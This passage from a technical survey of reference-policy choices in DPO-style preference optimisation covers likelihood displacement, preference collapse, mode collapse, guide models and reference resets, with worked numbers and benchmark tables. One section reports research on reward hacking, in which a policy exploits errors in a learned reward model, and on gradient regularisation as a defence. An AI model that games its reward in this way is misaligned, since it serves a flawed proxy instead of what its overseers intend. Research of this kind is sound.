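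They also derive a version with a hard constraint, E-CPOC, which requires each policy margin to exceed some minimum γ. Its loss turns out to be the same as a smoothed form of HyPO that Yuan and colleagues give. For a smoothing parameter τ, both replace the reference margin m with

(1/τ) · log( exp(τ·m) + exp(τ·γ) ),

which is a soft maximum of m and γ. Yang and colleagues prove guarantees for E-CPOC but leave its testing to future work. They did test an ordinary clipped reference margin as a baseline for CPO, and it did much worse, with a length-controlled win rate of 23.9% against 34.0% (under a newer judge, so these figures aren't comparable with those above). That comparison doesn't include DPO, so it doesn't contradict the gains Yuan and colleagues report over DPO, but it does suggest that clipping is sensitive to the setup.

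### When both answers lose probability

Training can correct the order of two answers without making the better one more likely, because under HyPO and CPO, as under DPO, the margin can grow while both probabilities fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss decreases. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

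Researchers had attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the SFT step. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes with a very small experiment. They trained models on a single prompt that asks for agreement or disagreement with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. The same thing happened when they skipped the SFT step.

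This happens because of how a network scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of that embedding with the token's own vector. The scores determine the probabilities. A training step that favors "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points the same way.

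Suppose the vectors have two components, one for negation and one for brevity, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which partly cancels what the two words share. Moving the hidden embedding one unit along this direction changes the score of "No" by 0, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 then become 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 2, which lowers the loss, but the probability of "Yes" has more than quadrupled.

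For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). They add up the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and found that the preferred responses lost more log-probability in sets with higher scores. Earlier work had suggested sorting by the number of edits between the two responses, but that didn't predict the losses.

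Their most worrying result comes from safety training. They sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on test prompts. A smaller Gemma model's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another moved probability to compliant responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT loss did.

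The reference does not cause displacement. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, it affects only the shape of the loss as a function of the policy margin, and the results hold for any shape that keeps pushing the margin up. Clipping the reference margin therefore does not protect against displacement, and it might make displacement worse because it pushes harder on pessimistic pairs.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response dominates the loss. The margin contains the logarithm of that response's probability, which goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero, so lowering this probability is enough to make the loss arbitrarily small. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. At β = 1, a policy that gives them 0.8 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.049. A policy that gives them 0.04 and 0.0001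 has a lower loss, 0.010, even though it makes the preferred response only one tenth as likely as the reference does.

Cho and colleagues' bounded version of DPO uses the reference a second time. It replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference's probabilities, which can't go to zero. With equal weights, the loss becomes 0.24 for the policy with probabilities 0.8 and 0.01, and 1.79 for the policy with 0.04 and 0.0001, well above the starting value of 0.69. They prove that with equal weights and a dataset of a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least half of its reference probability, as long as the policy starts at the reference and the loss falls at every step.

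### Penalising the reference's own answer

None of these losses uses an answer that the reference would give, unless it happens to be in the dataset. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds such an answer to training. For each prompt, the reference writes an answer by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at every step. The method then adds a penalty on the policy's probability of this answer to the ordinary DPO loss. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and in the best version its weight is proportional to the size of that error. Sun calls the method DPOP, which is also the name of an older, different variant of DPO.

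The idea is that the greedy answer shows what the reference tends to produce, and the policy may keep producing it unless the loss discourages it. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were as follows.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | DPO with the greedy-answer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.8% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 66.9% | 73.1% | 78.2% |

The best penalty uses the log-probability averaged per token, without comparing it with the reference. A penalty on the greedy answer's log-ratio to the reference reached 43.9% on the Llama model, and one that lowers the probability of each token separately reached 41.4%, slightly worse than plain DPO. Sun chose the settings by grid search and reports the best of them on the same benchmark, which probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, though several nearby settings also beat SimPO.

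Nobody rates the greedy answer in this method. The method penalises it only because of the policy's error on two other responses, and the greedy answer may be better than both. Since the error is measured on whole responses, a preferred response can also keep the penalty active merely by being long. Sun leaves open how to tell a bad habit that should be suppressed from an acceptable greedy response, and hasn't yet tested whether the penalty harms reasoning, factual accuracy or safety.

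## How the choice of reference and the strength of the penalty shape the tuned model

Sun's method suppresses one answer that the reference tends to give, whereas the standard penalised objective preserves all of the reference's tendencies unless the reward works against them. The optimal policy under this objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reference opens 30% of its answers with an apology, and those answers earn the same rewards as the rest, the optimal policy also apologises 30% of the time, whatever the value of β.

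A response with a reference probability of zero also has a probability of zero after tuning. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the policy can't collapse onto a few actions. That guarantee is weak for language models, because a positive probability can be negligibly small. To become as likely as a near-certain response, a response with a reference probability of 10^−100 needs a reward about 230β higher. At β = 0.1, the required difference is 23. A difference of 5 already means that people choose the higher-reward response 99.3% of the time.

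### Preference collapse

What the tuned model inherits from its reference matters most where people disagree. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether a tuned model's answers reflect the proportions in which people hold different preferences. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the Bradley-Terry model gives "apples" a reward 0.85 higher than "oranges". The table shows the optimal policy's probability of answering "apples" for three references and three values of β.

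| Reference's probability of "apples" | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 81% | 90% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 98% |

Only the even-handed reference at β = 1 gives the 70% that people's choices imply. A reference that already favours apples exaggerates the majority, and one that almost never outputs "apples" makes the majority's answer rare in the tuned model too. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference is so skewed that the tuned model almost never gives one side's answer. Lowering β weakens the reference's influence but also amplifies the reward difference, so the minority's answer nearly disappears instead. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because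 the training target is itself biased.

To measure how lopsided real references are, they sampled two responses to each prompt and computed one response's share of the pair's total probability. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length explain part of this. But the test compares exact wordings, and two long answers that express the same opinion can differ in probability by a factor of thousands. The extreme shares therefore don't show that the reference's probabilities for different opinions are equally lopsided. Showing that would require adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each opinion.

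Their remedy begins by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, which removes the reference. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which matches the preferences exactly. In practice, OPT-1.3B trained this way reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, and a value this high indicates meaningless text. Ziegler and colleagues had found the same with their entropy bonus.

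So Xiao and colleagues brought the reference back as a filter. Responses with a reference probability above a threshold α get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the usual log-ratio penalty. The best thresholds were 0.1 and 0.3. A whole paragraph would almost never have a probability that high, so the implementation presumably applies the thresholds to single tokens. They measured the mismatch between the model's choices and the reward model's on sampled pairs as a KL divergence, which fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This is a real improvement, though a large mismatch remains.

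Whether a model should match how often people choose each answer depends on the question. If 30% of people prefer oranges, a model that recommends oranges 30% of the time represents them fairly, but it shouldn't give a wrong answer to a sum 30% of the time just because 30% of raters chose it.

### Mode collapse among equally good answers

The tuned model may give only one of the good answers even when they all earn the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective's optimum is usually a model that does this, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent it.

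For example, a maths problem might have two correct solutions. The reference gives the common one with probability 0.300, the rare one with probability 0.003, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Policy | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.003 | 0.697 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.536 | 0.005 | 0.458 |
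| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | practically 0 |

Lowering β eliminates the wrong answers, but the common solution stays 100 times as likely as the rare one, because answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds at any β. Reducing the penalty is therefore a poor way to find unusual solutions.

When rewards differ only slightly, a low β can have the opposite problem and change the odds too much. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001 as an example of weak regularization. At that value, if the reference gives two answers equal probabilities, one scoring 0.91 becomes 22,000 times as likely as one scoring 0.90, though few people would trust a reward model to distinguish scores that close.

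Their correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows from the same formula. Two answers are equally likely at the optimum if the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the log of their reference odds. At β = 0.1, the rare solution above needs a bonus of 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46, after which each correct solution has a probability of almost 0.5. MARA gives such bonuses only to answers that are already good, and uses a good answer with a high reference probability as the anchor. They report more diverse outputs without a loss of quality for language models and for a model that generates molecules.

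Replacing the KL penalty with another smooth f-divergence still preserves the reference's odds between two equally rewarded responses, provided both remain possible. This is because an f-divergence averages a function of the ratio π/π_ref, and at the optimum this ratio depends on a response only through its reward. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues add that the optimal policy can also have a single dominant mode under forward KL, which averages over the reference's samples and has a reputation for preserving variety.

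*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of alternative divergences. It addresses training on problems with checkable answers, which often raises the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt but lowers the chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. These positions are partly compatible, because a different divergence can penalize the model more for abandoning some of the reference's answers, and so preserve more of them, without making a rare solution as likely as a common one.

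*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes rare successes count for more and leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. The KL penalty then only blends that distribution with the reference. The diagnosis fits well when rewards differ slightly. But when two solutions earn the same reward, shifting probability between them doesn't change the average, so the 100-to-1 ratio in the example comes entirely from the reference.

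### How strong the penalty should be

The most direct study of these choices in DPO is *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* by Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), who varied β, removed the reference, and replaced it with stronger models. They trained two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, which they call mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b, on UltraFeedback for up to three passes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the ranking accuracies are for held-out pairs.

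| β | mistral-7b score | Ranking accuracy | tulu-2-7b score | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Earlier projects had trained mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b at β = 0.1, but the best values turned out to be five to ten times smaller. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005, however, lowered mistral-7b's score by almost 4 points, and tulu-2-7b stopped producing usable text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model likewise scored best at 0.02 and produced degenerate output at 0.001. The scores don't rise smoothly, so differences of less than a point probably mean little.

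For mistral-7b, the implicit reward hardly improved as β fell, ranking between 72% and 77% of pairs correctly at every setting. The policy's own ranking accuracy rose by 21 points over the same range, because a smaller β lets the margins move further before the weights shrink. The degenerate tulu-2-7b model still ranked 68% of pairs correctly, which supports Chen and colleagues' caution about using ranking accuracy to measure quality.

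To find out what went wrong at low β, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the tuned and untuned models gave each token. Most tokens changed little on average, but a few changed enormously, and more did so when β was smaller. Among the frequent tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability. A model that is less likely to end its response writes longer ones, and outputs did generally lengthen as β fell. At β = 0.01, mistral-7b's answers were 1.75 times as long as before tuning.

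DPO's loss depends only on the total log-ratio of each response, so it doesn't prevent a large change in one token's probability if the total stays the same. A log-ratio of −10 has the same effect on the loss whether it is spread evenly over 200 tokens, which lowers each token's probability by about 5%, or falls entirely on the ending token, which makes stopping at that point 22,000 times less likely.

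### Removing the reference

Because the reference can limit a model, Liu and colleagues also tried training without one. They kept DPO's loss but used β · log π(y|x) as the implicit reward. They prove that this corresponds to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, whose optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β). In the product form, this is equivalent to a uniform reference, which makes a random string of letters as likely as a good answer before the reward is applied.

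A third version kept a reference but computed its probabilities without the prompt. The implicit reward was then β times the log-ratio between the policy's probability for a response given the prompt and the SFT model's probability for the same response without it. This log-ratio measures how much the prompt makes the response more likely.

| Reference for mistral-7b | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average length | Best β |
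|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | |
| SFT model with the prompt (DPO) | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |
| None | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |

Without a reference, the model gained 5 points over the untuned model, compared with nearly 9 with one, and its answers became more than three times as long. It made the ending token's probability more extreme overall, but where it placed that token differed less between good and bad answers. The reference seems to help mainly by making the loss respond to changes in the probability of stopping. Without one, a long answer's low log-probability counts against it from the start, and training has to make up the whole difference.

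The best β without a reference was 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger entropy bonus prevents degeneration. Another way to see it is through the gradient weight, which at β = 100 falls to 0.007 as soon as the preferred response leads by 0.05 nats, so training corrects wrongly ranked pairs and then has little further effect on them.

This comparison isolates the effect of the reference, but it doesn't settle whether methods designed to work without one are worse, because those methods add something in its place. ORPO, for example, adds an imitation loss on the preferred answers. It scored 14.7 in a comparable setup, which is better than the 13.42 of the published DPO model trained at β = 0.1 but worse than DPO at β = 0.01, so the ranking of the two methods depends on how well DPO's β is tuned.

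### A stronger reference

The reference doesn't have to be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 (mistral-v0.2), which scores 20.55 by itself, and llama-3-70b-instruct (34.40). They also used the mistral-7b model they had already tuned with DPO. The table gives the best score for each combination, with the best β in brackets.

| Reference | Its own score | mistral-7b | tulu-2-7b |
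|---|---|---|---|
| The untuned model itself | 7.57 / 8.50 | 16.25 (0.01) | 10.46 (0.02) |
| mistral-7b after DPO | 16.24 | 16.75 (1) | not tested |
| mistral-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 (1) | 7.85 (1) |
| llama-3-70b-instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 (0.01) | 11.17 (1) |

With mistral-v0.2 as the reference, mistral-7b gained another 4 points, while tulu-2-7b performed worse than before training and became degenerate at β = 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues attribute this to compatibility, saying that mistral-7b and mistral-v0.2 share a base model, while tulu-2-7b descends from Llama 2, a relative of Llama 3.

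Imitation of the reference could also explain much of the gain. If training starts from a model other than the reference, the initial log-ratios aren't zero, and the loss pulls the policy's margins up towards the reference's. At β = 10, the weight is almost 1 while the policy margin is well below the reference margin, and it falls to 0.007 once the policy margin is 0.5 nats above. The reward difference adds almost nothing to the target at this setting, yet mistral-7b still scored 18.74, achieving 88% of its total improvement with mistral-v0.2 as the reference. Its best score was just below the reference's 20.55. With the DPO-tuned reference, it also scored within about half a point of the reference.

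Imitation alone can't explain why Llama-3-70b-instruct, the strongest reference, helped so little. Mistral-7b did best with it at β = 0.01, where the reference matters less, and scored only 9.59 at β = 1. The two explanations probably work together, so that the tuned model approaches the reference's level only if the two models are similar enough. Each preference pair supplies only one reference margin, which a very different model may be able to match without learning the behaviour behind it.

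The evidence for compatibility is thin for the Llama models. It rests on a gain of 0.7 points when tulu-2-7b's own reference was replaced with a model ten times as large that uses a different tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). Liu and colleagues have no separate measure of similarity, so they judge it from the results it is meant to explain. They suggest KL divergence as a possible measure but expect estimates of it to be noisy. A useful control would be to fine-tune mistral-7b directly on mistral-v0.2's answers to the same prompts. If the resulting model also scored about 20, the preference labels would have contributed little.

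### A tuned model as a guide

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for using an already tuned model as the reference. They first train a model with DPO or SimPO, then return to the initial model and train it on the same data, with the tuned model as a frozen reference, which they call a guide.

Pan and colleagues argue that the guide helps by reweighting the pairs. Ordinary DPO starts every pair at a gradient weight of 1/2, but with a guide the weights differ from the first step. With β = 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 20 nats in the first round starts the second at a weight of σ(0.05 × 20) = 0.73, while a pair whose margin fell by 20 nats starts at 0.27. The second round therefore concentrates on pairs the model was able to learn in the first.

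| Starting model | DPO | Retrained with DPO guide | SimPO | Retrained with SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The retrained model beat its guide in every case, and in seven of eight comparisons on Arena-Hard. Imitating the guide can't explain that by itself. The extra computation can't either, because two passes of ordinary DPO scored 11.0% and 35.2% on the two Llama models, compared with 12.5% and 39.3% for Pre-DPO.

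In theory, though, a DPO guide adds nothing new. If the first round reaches its optimum at β₁, the guide is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β₁). A second round at β₂ then leads to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) · (1/β₁ + 1/β₂) ), rescaled to add up to 1.

This is the optimum of ordinary DPO with a smaller β. For Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, both rounds used 0.05, which is equivalent to a single round at 0.025. Pan and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO at 0.01 and preferred 0.05, so a lower effective β probably doesn't fully explain the benefit. Consistent with the reweighting account, the benefit more likely comes from the order in which the pairs act on a model that never reaches its optimum, and from how strongly they act. The best β was usually larger with a guide, as Liu and colleagues had found with stronger references.

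Pan and colleagues describe the guide as having foresight about what a model can learn from the data. To test this, they split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a guide on each. When the final training used the first half, the guide from the same half led to a score of 13.9%, the guide from the other half 12.9%, and ordinary DPO 11.6%. When it used the second half, the corresponding scores were 14.1%, 13.8% and 13.9%. The guide trained on the same half gave better results than the other guide both times, but on the second half it improved on ordinary DPO by only 0.2 percentage points.

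The guide lowers the weight of pairs whose labels conflict with its ranking. HyPO, the clipping method of Yuan and colleagues, raises the weight of such pairs and also improves on DPO in their tests. Lowering the weight makes sense if the label is wrong or the pair is too hard to learn, and raising it makes sense if the reference is wrong, but neither method can distinguish these cases.

### Pairs that other models wrote

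In the standard recipe, the SFT model generates both responses in each pair and also serves as the reference. In UltraFeedback, by contrast, several language models generated four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them. The version Liu and colleagues used pairs the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three. The reference therefore has to assign probabilities to responses it didn't generate and might never generate.

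With enough pairs and a policy that can represent any distribution, the DPO optimum doesn't depend on who wrote the responses. With ordinary datasets, the source of the responses matters in at least two ways. One is that the reference margin starts to reflect how familiar each response's style is to the reference. Suppose two answers have 300 tokens each, and the reference assigns one of them a log-probability that is 0.1 nats lower per token on average because of its style. That adds up to a reference margin of 30 nats between answers that may be equally good, and this margin carries over to the optimal policy. If people prefer the answer in the unfamiliar style, the pair is pessimistic.

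Making a rejected answer less likely also has little direct effect if the policy would almost never have written it. It affects the policy's real outputs only through the parameters they share. Fine-tuning the reference on the preferred answers first, as Rafailov and colleagues did, brings it closer only to the preferred half of the data.

The other solution is to make new pairs. For their two Instruct models, Pan and colleagues sampled six answers per prompt from the model itself, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. The two answers in each pair were more alike than in UltraFeedback. On average, their lengths differed by 22% to 30% of the longer answer, compared with 47% in UltraFeedback. DPO slightly outperformed SimPO on the new pairs, while SimPO had clearly won on the UltraFeedback pairs. The best β for DPO also rose, from 0.005 to 0.05 for Llama and from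 0.005 to 0.01 for Qwen, as one would expect if reference margins were smaller. But the starting models and the source of the labels changed too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### The policy behind the winning answers

Instead of adapting the data to the reference, one can take the reference from the data. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, imagine two unknown policies, one that wrote the preferred answers (π_w) and one that wrote the rejected answers (π_l). They penalise divergence from π_w, on the grounds that it is usually better than the SFT model, and also subtract β · log π_l(y|x) from the reward to push the model away from π_l. The optimal policy is then proportional to

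( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

π_w and π_l are unknown, but the formula uses only their ratio. Jang and colleagues estimate it by training a second network, called a discriminator, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. If the discriminator assigns an answer probability d of being preferred, the estimated ratio is d/(1 − d). For example, if d is 0.8 for the preferred answer in a pair and 0.3 for the rejected one, the ratios are 4 and 0.43, so the margin that replaces DPO's reference margin is log 4 − log 0.43 = 2.23. This margin is positive whenever the discriminator ranks the pair correctly.

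| Starting model and data | DPO | IRPO | IRPO, averaged per token | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.0% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second dataset | 46.6% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Base | 15.1% | 12.9% | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.4% | 28.1% | 28.0% | 32.8% |

The paper says IRPO consistently beats DPO and other methods with equally few settings to tune. On length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2.0, plain IRPO loses to DPO in one of the four cases and gains less than 3 points in the others. Its raw win rates improve by up to 15.4 points, so longer answers probably account for much of the advantage. SimPO wins in three cases, but it has an extra setting to tune. Jang and colleagues estimate that its full search takes 27 hours, compared with 11 for IRPO and 6 for DPO. All these methods damaged other abilities. On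 grade-school maths problems, the Llama model's score fell from 78% to 55% with IRPO and to 51% with DPO.

Using the ratio π_w/π_l as the reference also cancels the information about fluency that π_w contains. An answer that both policies give with equal probability has a ratio of 1, whether it is fluent and common or nonsensical and very rare. At the optimum, therefore, only the reward can favor fluent answers. Models trained with IRPO still write well in practice, presumably because they start out fluent and train for a limited time.

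### Several references at once

A developer might want a model to stay close to both a good conversationalist and a good programmer. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies exact solutions for objectives with more than one reference and how much data they require. For the usual reverse KL penalty, the basic result takes one line of algebra. If the penalty is a weighted average of the divergences from references π₁ and π₂, with weights a and 1 − a, the optimal policy is proportional to

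π₁(y|x)^a · π₂(y|x)^(1−a) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The two references therefore act as a single reference, their weighted geometric mean. Take the three answers A, B and C from earlier, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. One reference gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the other gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With equal weights, the combined reference is 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, and at β = 1 the optimal policy is 0.09, 0.28 and 0.63. B gains probability in the combined reference because both references give it 0.30, while A and C each get only 0.10 from one of them.

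A geometric mean is zero if either factor is zero, so the tuned model can't produce a response that either reference gives zero probability. If the programmer model never makes small talk, the tuned model can't either, even if the conversationalist model does it all the time. Penalising the forward KL instead combines the references by ordinary averaging, which keeps any response that at least one of them can produce.

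## Updating or dropping the reference during training

The references described so far stay frozen for a whole training run. A developer can also copy the current policy into the reference partway through training. After such a reference reset, the log-ratio compares a response's probability under the current policy with its probability under a recent version of that policy, rather than under the untuned model.

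The table shows the difference for the three answers A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. It uses β = 1, and each round trains the policy to its optimum, which becomes the reference for the next round.

| Round | A | B | C | Log-ratio of C to the current reference | Log-ratio of C to the untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | +1.23 | +1.23 |
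| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | +0.65 | +1.89 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | +0.26 | +2.15 |

In the third round, C's log-ratio is only 0.26, although C is 8.6 times as likely as it was under the untuned model. B's log-ratio changes sign, from +0.23 in the first round to −0.35 in the second, because the soft value rises from 0.77 to 1.35.

The log-ratios from successive rounds add up to the log-ratio against the untuned model (1.23 + 0.65 + 0.26 ≈ 2.15), because the intermediate probabilities cancel. Each round's penalty covers only that round's log-ratio, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the untuned model in total.

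### Many rounds and one small β

The optimum of each round is its reference multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Write π₀ for the untuned model and π_k for the policy after k rounds. Then

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β),

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β),

and after k rounds

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β) = π₀ · exp( r / (β/k) ).

This is the optimum of a single round with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. The three rounds above lead to the same policy as one round at β = 1/3. In theory, any policy reached through resets can also be reached with a smaller β. Answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the untuned model, however many resets there are. The derivation assumes that every round reaches its optimum and that the reward function stays the same.

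Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and then show that it fails in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human raters. The large model labelled the preference pairs used to train a smaller reward model. They trained the policy with GRPO on the smaller model's scores and treated the large model's scores for the final summaries as the true reward.

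Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference to one with β = 0.3 that reset the reference every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps, the second run had completed six rounds, which by the formula is equivalent to a single β of 0.3/6 = 0.05, so the two runs should have produced similar policies. The two policies scored about the same on the smaller reward model, but the one trained with resets had a much higher true reward. No fixed β the researchers tried matched it. They also tried keeping the original reference and using β/i in round i, which has the same optimum in each round as resetting. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resetting.

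The table shows how often the true reward favoured the model's summary over a human-written one.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Two identical policies would have identical true rewards, so at least one of the runs must not have reached the shared optimum. The formula doesn't specify which policy a run produces if it doesn't reach that optimum.

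Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is about sharp peaks in the learned reward. If the reward model gives very different scores to two nearly identical summaries, one of the scores is likely to be wrong, because people would probably rate the two about equally. A policy on a narrow peak of the learned reward is therefore probably exploiting an error. In their runs, the gradient was large just after each reset, while the reward was climbing, and shrank with further training once the reward levelled off. The policy also became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's latest summaries. The next round then started from a region where the reward model was more reliable, and the penalty kept the policy near that region, which lowering β while keeping the old reference doesn't do.

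The proof covers continuous actions and requires a measure of distance between responses, which text doesn't obviously have. The measurements are also correlations from training a 1-billion-parameter model. A more direct test penalised the size of the gradient itself, with no KL term. The Qwen2.5 models had these win rates on AlpacaFarm instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
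|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, no KL | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every size, which supports the explanation. But resets no longer had an advantage over a fixed reference. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, which may have been too short for resets to help, since longer rounds worked better in the summarisation task. So far, the evidence that resets have a large benefit over a well-chosen β comes mostly from that one task.

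### Moving the reference in DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, had already applied a moving reference to DPO. They call the method TR-DPO, after trust-region optimisation, in which each step has to stay within a limited range of the current point. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update blends the parameters of the two networks after every step:

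new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference.

With α = 0 this is ordinary DPO.

A hard update makes every policy margin equal to its reference margin, so the gradient weight of every pair returns to 0.5. At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin has grown by 30 nats has a weight of 0.05 just before the update and 0.5 just after it. Training then increases the margin again, even if the policy already fitted the pair's label. When 73% of people prefer one answer, ordinary DPO at β = 1 stops once the margin has grown by 1 nat. Training to convergence three times, with a hard update between rounds, would raise the margin by 3 nats, which is what ordinary DPO would do if 95% of people preferred that answer. Repeated hard updates therefore exaggerate majority preferences, as a smaller β does.

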